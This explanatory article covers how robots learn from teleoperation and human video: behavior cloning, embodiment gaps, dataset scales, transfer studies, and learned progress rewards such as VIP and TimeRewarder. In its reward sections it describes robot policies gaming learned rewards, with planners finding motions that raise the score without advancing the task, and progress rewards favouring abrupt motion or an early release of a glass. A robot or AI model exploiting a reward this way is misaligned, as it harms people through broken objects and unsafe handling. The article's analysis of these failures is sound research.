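# Human demonstrations and human videos as behavior and reward priors for robots

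## How robots learn from teleoperation and from videos of people

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching robots skills from recordings of people, instead of programming each motion by hand. The recordings come in two main kinds. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot while a computer logs the robot's camera images, joint positions and commands. Egocentric video comes from a camera that someone wears on the head or chest while working with their own hands, without a robot. Developers use either kind to train a policy, which is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions.

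Such recordings are useful because robot training data is scarce. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* compares the problem with that of language models, which had a ready stock of text to train on (some 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, by a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI). No comparable public stock of robot experience exists, so people have to create it. The task of setting a drinking glass on a shelf shows how they do this and what a robot learns from it.

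### Teleoperation and behavior cloning

In a common arrangement, the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand and the robot's "follower" arm copies the motion. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a study of a robot arm that follows a surgeon's thread, recorded ten frames a second. Each frame held the camera images, six numbers for the state of the robot (five joints and the gripper), and six numbers for the position of the leader arm. The leader arm's position served as the action, meaning where the operator sent the robot next. The whole dataset came to 160 episodes and 32,374 frames, or less than an hour of demonstration.

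Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the last of these from the rest. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over the recordings:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(\tau,\,l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t},\, l)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of demonstrations, $\tau$ is one of them, $T$ is the number of steps in it, $l$ is its instruction ("put the glass on the shelf"), $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the operator took at that step. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to each action it might take. Training adjusts the parameters to make the operator's recorded action at each step more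 probable. For example, if developers have sorted the arm's possible movements into bins, a step adds 0.69 to the loss when the policy gave the operator's bin a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 when it gave that bin a probability of 0.1.

The formula has no term for the outcome, so whether the glass survived matters only if it affects which recordings go into $\mathcal{D}$. The formula also weights every step equally, so a tenth of a second of free movement through the air counts as much as the tenth of a second when the base touches the wood.

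Developers need to take care when people do the job in more than one way. If half the operators steer left around a jug and half steer right, a policy that outputs the average movement hits the jug. Many current systems therefore use diffusion or flow matching, which refine random noise step by step into a motion and can keep both routes available. (These methods replace the exact log-probability above with a related loss, but still aim to reproduce the operator's action.) Compounding errors are harder to remove. Small errors carry the robot into positions that no operator visited, where its predictions get worse and carry it further off. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a report from the company Physical Intelligence, give these errors as a reason for going beyond imitation, and add that a purely imitative policy is at best as good as its demonstrations.

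### Video and the embodiment gap

If the same person wears a head-mounted camera and puts the glass away by hand, the video shows the whole job but contains no commands, so the actions must be inferred. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done. Software first estimates the positions of the hand's joints in every frame. These positions are relative to the camera, so a still hand seems to move whenever the wearer's head turns. Another program therefore reconstructs the camera's path and corrects for it. Some systems fill in the hand's motion when it leaves the picture, and some also reconstruct the glass, because the hand's path alone doesn't determine where the fingers make contact. Retargeting then converts the hand's path into positions the robot can reach.

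Retargeting has to overcome the embodiment gap, which is the mismatch between a person and a robot in shape, viewpoint and available movements. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) uses recordings that describe each hand by the position and orientation of its root and by 22 finger-joint angles, but its target robot has parallel-jaw grippers. The developers kept the path of each hand and reduced the 22 angles to a single number, the width of the gripper's opening. If a person steadies a glass with a little finger under its base, the converted data records at most a slightly different width.

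Wang and colleagues point out that video does not show friction or how hard the person squeezed, so a path retargeted from it can respect every joint limit of the robot and still let the object slip. When a teleoperated demonstration succeeds, the operator has already found a grip that works with the robot's own gripper.

Not every method attempts the full conversion. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, a study from the data company Scale, put human and robot recordings into one format. Their policy predicts where the hand or gripper should move, and the joint angles are then calculated with standard geometry. Other developers use the video only to train the part of the network that processes images, and get the actions from teleoperation. Still others use latent actions, described by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) in *Vision-Language-Action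 Models for Robotics*. A network compresses the change between two video frames into a short code, and a model learns to predict that code from the earlier frame and an instruction. The developers later replace the part that outputs codes with one that outputs robot commands. Most of these methods need some teleoperated data before the robot can move, but Wang and colleagues cite two exceptions, Phantom and EgoEngine, whose developers report running them without robot demonstrations in the settings they tested.

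### How much of each there is

Open teleoperation datasets can run to thousands of hours. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of over 3,500 hours, covering 195 tasks on a single type of two-armed robot. It lists the closest comparable collection, AgiBot World, at about 3,000 hours. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) counts over a million trajectories in that collection, which suggests an average length of about ten seconds. DROID, a curated dataset from a single-armed robot, has 350 hours. Some companies have more private data. Amin and colleagues, for example, trained on "tens of thousands of hours" of demonstrations.

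Egocentric video collections used to be similar in size. Ego4D, long the standard collection, has 3,670 hours of video from 931 wearers (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*). Collections with hand tracking, which matters more for robots, were smaller. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists EgoDex at 829 hours and EgoVerse at 1,362 hours from 2,087 people.

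Datasets of human video then became much larger. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, reported in September 2026 that the company Lightwheel had released 100,000 hours of egocentric video. According to O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours in November from an internal corpus of a million hours. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that the startup Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of household chore video every month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. One month of Micro1's video is about 45 times the 3,500 hours of teleoperation above.

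Raw hour counts overstate the amount of useful video, however. The founder of another supplier told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) assembled a training corpus of 50,000 hours from a pool that includes Lightwheel's release and HumanNet, a million-hour collection of first-person and third-person footage. Wang and colleagues also warn that the scale of human video and robot data can't be compared universally, because datasets overlap and count differently. Still, the gap is large enough that these problems hardly affect which kind of data is more plentiful.

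### From a pretrained model to a robot policy

Researchers now use much of this data to train vision-language-action models (VLAs). Kawaharazuka and colleagues define a VLA as a system that takes camera images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates the robot's control commands. This definition excludes language models that only select from a set of existing skills.

Developers train a VLA in stages, as Li and colleagues describe. Pretraining uses captioned pictures, text, and video descriptions from the internet. The model can then identify a wine glass in a photograph and relate it to the word "shelf", but it can't move an arm. It learns movements through fine-tuning on robot demonstrations with the behavior-cloning loss. Developers often train on egocentric video between these two stages. *EgoScale* (2026), for instance, used 20,854 hours of it before a much smaller stage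 that included four hours of robot data. In practice, the stages aren't strictly separate, and Amin and colleagues mix web data with demonstrations from many robots in a single pretraining run.

Some developers stop there, while others continue with reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, in which the policy tries the task and training shifts it toward behavior that earns more reward. Amin and colleagues use a simple reward based on a person labeling each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy loses one point for every time step, nothing for a successful ending, and a large fixed number of points for a failed one.

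Two quantities turn this into a training signal. The value function, written $V$, gives the total reward that the policy can expect from the present situation onward. For a task that nearly always succeeds, that is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage $A$ compares what follows an action with what the value function predicted beforehand:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N})\right]-V(o_t)$$

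where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $N$ is how many steps the comparison looks ahead. Say that the glass is near the shelf and $V$ stands at −100, about a hundred steps from the end. The robot takes ten steps, pays ten points, and arrives at a situation with a value of −85. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of expectation. Had it spent those ten steps easing the glass down and reached only −95, the advantage would have been −5. Care pays under this reward only where it raises the chance of success by enough to make up for the lost time.

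Amin and colleagues then mark each recorded action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and negative otherwise. They retrain the policy on all the data with the mark as an extra input, and set the mark to positive at run time. They mark every correction by a human operator as positive, regardless of its computed advantage, and call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct the robot well.

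Human data enters this recipe in two places. The policy copies the operators, which gives it a behavior prior, meaning that it has some of their tendencies before any reward applies. The value function also starts from the demonstrations, learning to predict how many more steps the operator needed. A reward prior is a reward or value function that comes from human data and that developers use to train or judge a robot. In this case, engineers wrote the reward and learned only the value function from people. Other systems learn the reward too, for example by ordering the frames of a video from start to finish and rewarding the robot for getting further along, which is called a progress reward.

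The same fifty recordings can encourage different behavior depending on whether they are used for imitation or to define a reward. If the operator always lowered the glass slowly, a policy that imitates her will tend to lower it slowly. A progress reward from the same recordings increases as the glass gets nearer to standing on the shelf, and a robot may well earn that reward sooner by letting go a centimeter early.

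### Habit, caution, convention and norm

A recording of the glass going onto the shelf also captures how the operator puts it there. For example, in all fifty placements the operator might swing the arm in from the left, slow down over the last few centimeters, stand the glass upside down, and keep it clear of the shelf's edge.

The swing from the left is a habit, something she does regularly, perhaps because her camera view is better on that side and perhaps for no reason. Slowing down is caution, which means taking extra time or effort to lower the risk of harm. Standing glasses upside down is a convention, a shared way of doing something that could be done in other ways. Standing them rim up would work as well if the whole household did it. Keeping the glass away from the edge, where a child could knock it off, is a norm in most homes, a standard for what people ought to do rather than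 what they usually do.

A habit and a norm can look identical on camera, but only departing from a norm gives someone grounds for complaint. An operator who usually swings the glass in from the left can come in from the right without doing anything wrong, but she shouldn't leave the glass hanging over the edge, even if it doesn't fall. Frequency doesn't distinguish the two. She might swing in from the left in all fifty placements, and it could still be just a habit. If she was tired and left the glass overhanging in twenty of them, that wouldn't make it acceptable. Behavior cloning uses only the frequencies, so it trains the policy to copy the swing along with the distance from the edge. From the tired operator's recordings, it would produce a robot that, in situations that look alike, leaves the glass overhanging about two times in five.

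(The categories do run into each other. A convention hardens into a norm once people hold one another to it, as they do with the side of the road, and a given piece of caution may be someone's duty or just their temperament.)

Doriwala and colleagues ran into a small instance of this. One of their tasks was to put a cup on a saucer. The instruction mentioned only the placement, but in the training data the cup passed from one arm to the other on the way. The trained policy sometimes skipped the handoff, or abandoned it after a fumble and set the cup down with the first arm. The researchers did not score the handoff because the instruction did not call for it. That seems sensible, but they could not have decided it from the demonstrations alone, which included the handoff without indicating whether it mattered. In the surgical study mentioned earlier, one person drove the leader arm in all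 160 episodes to keep the style of motion consistent. This consistency probably makes the data easier to learn from, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the data which motions the job requires and which are that person's habits.

There is disagreement about how much of this the robot learns, and how. One view is that a policy that imitates people closely enough learns their caution along with their movements. Another is that videos of people are evidence of what people want, and that the robot should derive its reward from them whether or not it copies the motions. A third, opposed to both, is that norms have to be stated in words, because watching what people do cannot by itself establish what they ought to do.

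## The view that imitating people brings human caution with it

Someone putting glasses on a shelf avoids many things that nobody told her to avoid, such as throwing a glass or sweeping a vase to the floor to make room. A robot that imitated her well enough would avoid them too, without an engineer having to anticipate each one. This is the main attraction of the view that imitating people brings human caution with it. The strongest case for this view combines an argument about what a good imitator never does with an argument about what people can show but can't explain.

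### Acts that no demonstrator would perform

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, and the support argument takes its name from this. Let $\pi_D(a\mid h)$ be the probability that a demonstrator takes action $a$ after everything that has happened so far, $h$. Let $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ be the probability that the world responds with observation $o$. The probability of a whole sequence of events is then

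$$P_D(a_1,o_2,a_2,o_3,\dots)=\prod_t \pi_D(a_t\mid h_t)\;\mu(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

A perfect imitator follows the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$, and the world responds the same way whoever acts. Every sequence is therefore as probable with the imitator as with the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator would never sweep the vase to the floor, the imitator wouldn't either.

Rewards don't bring human caution with them. An engineer who rewards a robot for speed and success has to foresee every shortcut this encourages, and the robot may find one she missed. Imitation also carries over how much people do something, as well as what they avoid doing. A robot that imitated local drivers would also keep to the local side of the road without anyone telling it which side that is.

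Even in this ideal case, a robot would be only as cautious as its demonstrators, including any who were tired. That would still be good enough for many household jobs, since most people carry glasses around for years without hurting anyone.

### What people show but cannot write down

Most adults can easily carry a full cup of coffee across a room, but they would have trouble writing instructions for it. "Keep the cup level" is wrong, because tilting the cup slightly as it speeds up helps keep the coffee in. The right speed depends on how full, wide and hot the cup is, and on who might step out of a doorway. People adjust to all of this without working it out, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge.

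If people can't state the rule, engineers can't put it in a reward or an instruction. But a person can still carry the cup fifty times in front of a camera, and each recording shows a solution. Singh, Loquercio and colleagues rely on something like this in *Hand-Object Interaction Pretraining from Videos* when they list, among the advantages of videos, that they "reflect natural or socially acceptable behaviors that we want robots to emulate".

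They also concede that video hardly shows how hard the fingers press. This weakens the argument more than most gaps would, because how hard to squeeze a paper cup is exactly the kind of thing people know but can't put into words. Teleoperation does better because the recordings include the gripper's commands, although the operator chose those commands for a gripper rather than a hand, and often without feeling the cup.

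### Demonstration-guided learning and motion priors

Since 2017, roboticists have had some evidence that robots trained on demonstrations can pick up qualities nobody specified. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, published that year, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand on a weighted sum of two losses, one for earning reward and one for imitating human recordings. They reported that the resulting motions were more natural and more robust than those from RL alone, even though the reward did not include naturalness.

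Adversarial motion priors, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for animated characters in a physics simulator, let a policy imitate human motion more flexibly. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded motion from the policy's motion, and the policy gets extra reward when the discriminator can't tell them apart. The discriminator therefore serves as a reward prior as well as a guide to behavior. The policy doesn't have to follow any particular recording, so it can do new tasks in a human style. That style provides only limited caution, though, because a brisk, humanlike arm swing can pass as natural whether or not someone is standing in the way.

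Singh and colleagues went further and started with ordinary videos. They reconstructed the hand and the object in three dimensions, mapped the hand's motion to a robot in a simulator, and repeated this while varying the table and the robot's starting position. This turned about 450 videos into roughly 70,000 robot trajectories. They trained a policy on these trajectories without targeting a particular task, then fine-tuned it with RL.

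To test the grip, the researchers pushed each held object in a random direction with a force equal to its weight. Policies that started from the videos were more than three times as robust as policies trained from scratch. The advantage shrank when they hid the object from the policy during pretraining, so it seems to come partly from how people's hands relate to objects, not just from typical hand shapes.

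This is a real benefit, and it supports the 2017 finding about robustness. But the test measures only whether the robot keeps hold of the object when shoved. A robot could pass while squeezing hard enough to break a wine glass.

The same experiments show a drawback of imitating people closely. Singh and colleagues ran the 2017 method as a baseline and found that it did worse than theirs, especially on tasks unlike the recordings, such as throwing objects into a basket. They argue that its imitation term keeps the robot exploring near the recorded motions. They also found that adversarial training was unstable and worked poorly with larger amounts of data. Much recent work instead uses the human data in pretraining, and some developers add a KL penalty during RL to keep the policy near its starting point.

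### What the transfer studies measured

If robots learn caution from human recordings, more recordings should presumably make them more careful. Several recent studies varied the amount or kind of human data and found good evidence that something transfers to the robots.

*EgoScale* tested the effect of quantity most directly. Its developers pretrained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video, the last being nearly all of their 20,854 hours. They then fine-tuned each version on teleoperated demonstrations of five tasks, which included sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with the smallest amount of video to 0.71 with the largest. The error in predicting people's hand motions fell along with it, very nearly in line with

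$$L=0.024-0.003\,\ln D$$

where $D$ is the amount of video. (The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the error would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, so the unit is presumably thousands of hours.) Each doubling of the video takes about 0.002 off the error.

Neither number measures caution. The prediction error is the average squared distance between predicted and actual hand motion, so a centimeter too high counts the same as a centimeter too low, even if only one of them knocks over the cup. The completion scores come a little closer, since a robot that sorted a card correctly lost a tenth of a point for a minor disturbance, and lifting the entire deck earned nothing. But the syringe task, where care might matter most, gave points for drawing the liquid, injecting it and throwing the syringe away, with no deduction for spills.

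One comparison in *EgoScale* supports the tacit-knowledge argument. When the developers pretrained on wrist motions alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Including finger motions, converted to the joint angles of the robot's hand, gave the most consistent results. So the robot learned something about grasping from the videos that would be tedious to write down, even though the videos contained no force data.

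Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, found less benefit for the fingers. They held the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by about a fifth, but the errors for wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. This weakens the example of the full cup, because keeping a cup level depends on wrist rotation. The two studies may not conflict, because *EgoScale* used far more video and described the hand by its joints, and its own trials with fingertip positions also gave uneven results. Still, large movements seem to transfer more easily than the small ones that much careful handling depends on.

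*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, examines when a robot model becomes able to learn from human video. The researchers collected three to five hours of human video for each of four tasks and mixed it in equal parts with teleoperated data from the most similar task. Each test involved something that only the human videos showed, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a new sorting rule. Success at tidying a spice rack rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table rose from 53% to 63%. The human videos helped only models that had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. They didn't help models with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the full variety.

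The egg-sorting task in Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) is probably the nearest thing in these studies to learning a convention. The teleoperated data showed eggs going into cartons, and the human videos showed them sorted into different cartons by color. The robot sorted 57% of the eggs correctly without the videos, which the researchers describe as random placement, and 78% with them. The dresser task was similar, with jewelry belonging in the jewelry box and hair ties in the organizer. The robot learned an arrangement that could easily have been different, with some help from language, because the researchers had labeled the steps of the videos in words.

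The egg score measures how many eggs end up in the right place, not how gently the robot handles them. The human videos could not have taught the robot much about gentleness, because Kareer and colleagues found it too hard to estimate how far a person's hand was open around an object. The robot therefore learned when and how to close its gripper from teleoperation alone. The later conference version adds a more dexterous task, sorting tools into a box and latching the lid. Human video raised the score on that task by 59 percentage points, but this score also measures progress through the task rather than gentleness.

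The claim that human video can beat robot data comes from Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both further on the same 15 robot tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the prediction errors were similar, at 0.0067 for the human-video model and 0.0071 for the robot-data model. On 25 tasks that neither model had trained on, the errors were 0.0204 and 0.0254, about 20% lower for the human-video model.

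That comparison measured only prediction error. Ma and colleagues also tested a real robot, which succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones after egocentric pretraining, compared with 40% and 0% without it. They did not compare it with the model trained on robot data. Equal hours also did not mean equal numbers of trajectories, because people work faster than teleoperated arms. The 100-hour human dataset held about 45,000 trajectories, and the 100-hour robot dataset held about 8,000.

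Ma and colleagues count the idle stretches in teleoperation as uninformative, which is probably right for learning to move. But during some of those stretches, the operator may be checking the grip before lifting. Removing the pauses leaves more motion in each hour of data but might also remove examples of caution, and none of these studies checked whether it does.

*ActiveScale* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a robot learn a cautious habit from people. People look before they reach, bending to see under a table or peering into a bag as they open it, and a head-mounted camera records these movements. Zhou and colleagues gave a robot a third arm to carry its camera and trained it on over 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings, followed by 150 teleoperated demonstrations for each of five tasks. Its average success rate was 70%, compared with 30% for a standard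 model given the same demonstrations. The robot looked inside a backpack while opening it, then took out the bottle.

The 40-point gain came from the whole method, which included a new way of representing camera positions and past images. A separate test showed that the extra training stage helped overall, but that stage used equal parts human and robot data, so it is unclear how much the human data contributed. All five tasks also required the robot to look in order to succeed. Looking for a bottle and checking that no child's fingers are in a drawer are similar movements, but only the first affects the score. The results therefore don't show whether a robot would learn to make such safety checks from people, which would require a test of careful behavior itself.

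### Small errors and unfamiliar situations

The support argument is about a perfect imitator, and no trained policy is one. Suppose that, in the situations demonstrators get into, the policy puts on average a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability on the wrong actions. Over a task of $T$ steps, the probability of any event $E$ then satisfies

$$P_\pi(E)\;\le\;P_D(E)+T\varepsilon$$

To see why, suppose the robot and a demonstrator start in the same situation and make the same choices whenever they can. Until their choices first differ, the same things happen to both. The chance that their choices differ at any point before the end is at most $T\varepsilon$.

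A 30-second task at ten steps a second has 300 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.3, so an event that never happens to a person could happen to the robot in up to 30% of attempts. If the error rate is the same at every step, the robot leaves the human path in about 26% of attempts. If it can't return, an average of 41 of the 300 steps come after it leaves, counting all attempts. If it recovered immediately after each error, the average would be 0.3 wrong steps.

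This is an upper bound, and many departures are harmless (the glass may land two millimeters to the left). The robot's behavior after a departure is what matters, and the imitation loss gives little guidance on it because the loss has terms only for situations in the recordings. A careful person who bumps a full cup stops and steadies it. If nobody bumped a cup in the recordings, the policy has no example of steadying one and might keep moving toward the table.

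A robot trained to imitate people can also make mistakes that people don't make. Kareer and colleagues describe a robot whose planning component was trained without human videos. The component kept issuing the command to pick up a spice bottle long after the robot had picked it up. Its training data still came from people teleoperating robots, but no teleoperator would keep trying to pick up a bottle already in the gripper. Zhou and colleagues' standard model stalled in front of a table without attempting a grasp when the object was out of view underneath.

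Defenders of the view can answer that broader data leaves fewer unfamiliar situations. The trials with new objects in *HumanScale* and the steady fall in error in *EgoScale* support this answer. It is a good reply for ordinary situations but a weaker one for dangerous situations, which are rare in the recordings because people are careful. If one moment in 10,000 calls for pulling the hand back, a policy can get every such moment wrong and hardly change its average error.

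More data doesn't help at all when the person acted on something the robot can't observe. Imagine opaque mugs with lids, of which 80% are empty. People heft each mug a little, then lift the empty ones quickly and the full ones slowly. If the recordings contain only images, full and empty mugs look alike, and the best possible imitator learns a mixture:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_u P(u\mid o)\,\pi_D(a\mid o,u)$$

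Here $o$ is what the robot sees and $u$ is what only the person could feel. This policy matches the recordings exactly, yet it lifts 80% of the full mugs quickly, which no demonstrator ever did. The support argument therefore holds only if the robot can perceive whatever the person's caution depended on.

Researchers have long known that unfamiliar situations are a problem for imitation. In DAgger, the robot acts for itself and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, so that later training covers them. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) notes that DAgger has theoretical guarantees but doesn't guarantee safety. Its own method, tested on a simulated balancing pole and a simulated running robot, limits the probability of failure while letting the learner act as often as possible. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes this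 approach as returning control to the demonstrator wherever the robot and the demonstrator would probably act very differently. It also mentions methods that try to match the expert's tail risk, meaning how bad the worst outcomes are. Matching tail risk comes closer to copying caution than matching the average motion does.

Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, restore the support argument in its most general form. They consider a world that never resets, where one mistake can lead to completely different events. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and asks the demonstrator for help with the leftover probability. For example, if it is sure only that a person would go left at least 60% of the time and right at least 10%, it goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks the rest of the time.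 If the person would never take an action, its true probability is zero, so a correct underestimate is also zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper limit. Requests for help quickly become rarer.

Ordinary behavior cloning has no option to defer to a person. It assigns all of its probability to actions, even when it has no good basis for choosing one. A household robot with this option would need a person on call who could respond in time to prevent accidents such as spilled coffee.

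## The view that videos of people reveal what they want: rewards learned from video

A policy that copies people has little guidance once it leaves the path they took. If the robot could instead infer from the videos what the person was trying to achieve, it could judge whether a new situation is better or worse than the last one, and recover from a bump that doesn't appear in any video. It also wouldn't need to move like a person. If the person wanted a glass on the shelf, a gripper could put it there by a route no hand would take.

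Researchers call inferring rewards from behavior inverse reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning derives behavior from rewards. The inference is difficult because many rewards can explain the same behavior. Someone who lowers a glass slowly may be protecting the glass, trying not to wake a child, or favoring a sore wrist. Every method therefore needs an assumption about how people's behavior relates to what they want. Most methods for video assume that the last frame shows what the person wanted and that the earlier frames lead there. The order of the frames then provides the labels, so nobody has to annotate the video. But this approach assumes that time was the only thing the person was trying to minimize.

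### Distance to the final frame

An early version of this idea is Value-Implicit Pre-training, or VIP. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a network $\phi$ on part of Ego4D, the large collection of egocentric video. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To give the robot a task, a user supplies a picture $g$ of the finished result, such as the glass standing on the shelf. The reward for a step is the amount by which it brings the camera image closer to that picture:

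$$R(o_t,o_{t+1};g)=\lVert\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\rVert-\lVert\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\rVert$$

These distances are meaningful only if the network places images close together when it takes little work to get from one to the other. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues treated every clip as a person's attempt to reach its last frame, with a reward of minus one for each frame until she gets there. The value of a frame is minus the number of frames still to go, with later ones counting for less. Learning such a value function normally requires knowing the person's actions, which video doesn't contain, so they rewrote the problem in an equivalent form, its dual, that doesn't include the actions. The trained network needs no robot data to produce a reward.

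VIP's reward was first tested in a simulated kitchen, on 12 tasks filmed from three angles. A planner tried sequences of movements and kept the ones that scored best. With VIP's reward, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when it could search more sequences. With rewards from other image networks, more searching often made the results worse, because the planner found movements that raised the score without advancing the task.

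On a real robot arm, they used the reward to give some parts of about 20 demonstrations per task more weight in training. They multiplied each recorded action's term in the behavior-cloning loss by $e^{\tau R}$, where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much the reward matters. Compared with plain cloning on the same image network, success rose from 50% to 100% at closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% at pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% at placing a toy melon, and from 20% to 90% at folding a towel. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the gains on the last two tasks are large. Videos of people doing chores evidently contain information about which moments of a robot's task matter.

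### Distance in time between two frames

VIP needs a picture of the goal, and its distances are least informative when the robot is far from that picture. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, avoid the goal picture by asking a simpler question about any two frames of a video, namely how far apart they are in time. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, they train a model $F_\theta$ to predict

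$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

The distance is 1 from the first frame to the last, and −1 in the opposite direction. Pairs in reverse order show the model what undoing a task looks like, which successful videos otherwise never show. The developers also sample short gaps more often than long ones, so that the model learns to notice small changes. When the robot practices, its reward at each step is the predicted distance between two consecutive camera images, plus a bonus for success:

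$$r_t=F_\theta(o_t,o_{t+1})+\alpha\, s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A robot that stalls earns almost no reward, and one that goes backward receives a negative reward.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten tasks in Meta-World, a simulator for robot arms. The learned reward gave the best results on nine of them, with nearly perfect success after 200,000 steps of practice, and on nine it also beat the simulator designers' handwritten reward. Most of this evidence comes from robot video, since the 100 training videos for each task showed a simulated robot following a script. For three tasks, the researchers instead used 20 videos of people and a single video of the simulated robot. Either source alone led to low success, but the two together did much better. Adding the human videos to all 100 robot videos sped up learning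 slightly and hardly changed the final results. Human video could therefore make up for missing robot video but couldn't replace it entirely. Liu and colleagues did all of the reinforcement learning in simulation.

Liu and colleagues also point out a weakness that affects careful work. The same image can occur twice in a task, for example when the hand approaches a drawer and again when it withdraws. If those moments are four steps and one step from the end, a model that sees only single frames predicts the average, 2.5 steps, for both. A person who puts a glass back down to get a better grip passes through much the same images in reverse order, which the model has learned to score as lost progress. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames, which would help it distinguish the approach from the withdrawal but wouldn't by itself lead it to reward the second grip.

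### A gentle path and an abrupt one

Dividing by $T-1$ removes the effect of the person's overall pace. The video adds up to one unit of progress whether she takes four seconds or ten to put the glass away, so a robot can collect the same total at either speed.

Say that a glass is 10 units from its place on the shelf. On a gentle path the robot covers one unit per step and arrives in 10 steps. On an abrupt path it covers 2.5 units per step and arrives in 4. The reward is the distance covered. Most reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the reward at each later step by one more factor slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. With $\gamma=0.95$, the two totals are

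$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}0.95^k\approx 8.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.5\sum_{k=0}^{3}0.95^k\approx 9.27$$

| | Gentle path | Abrupt path |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 4 |
| Reward per step | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total without discounting | 10 | 10 |
| Total with a discount factor of 0.95 | 8.03 | 9.27 |
| Total with a discount factor of 0.99 | 9.56 | 9.85 |

Liu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the difference small here, but real tasks have more steps, so the difference grows. If the gentle path takes 100 steps of 0.1 units and the abrupt path takes 40 steps of 0.25, the discounted total is 6.34 for the gentle path and 8.28 for the abrupt one.

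The formula for VIP's reward makes it possible to see where the preference for speed comes from. Writing $D_t$ for the distance that remains at step $t$,

$$D_t-D_{t+1}=\underbrace{(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1})}_{\text{shaping}}\;-\;\underbrace{(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}}_{\text{charge for not having arrived}}$$

The discounted sum of the shaping part is exactly 10 on both paths, because everything except the starting distance cancels. The other part subtracts a penalty at every step for the distance still to go. The penalties total 1.97 on the gentle path and 0.73 on the abrupt path. Engineers can remove them by using the shaping part alone, which would give both paths the same return. But they usually add a bonus for success, which is also discounted. A bonus of 10 on the last step is worth 6.30 on the gentle path and 8.57 on the abrupt one. So a progress reward at best gives both paths the same return,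 and in practice it tends to give the abrupt path a higher one.

These rewards give the robot some reason to be careful, because the abrupt path will sometimes break the glass, and a broken glass doesn't look like the goal picture. How much reason depends on how much reward the robot loses when a glass breaks. If the gentle path never breaks the glass and a breakage wipes out the whole reward, the abrupt path still earns more on average until it breaks about 13% of the glasses. If a breakage removes only the reward for the last step, the threshold is 58%. Most households would want a robot to slow down well before either point. Also, a chipped base or a scratched shelf may hardly change the camera image.

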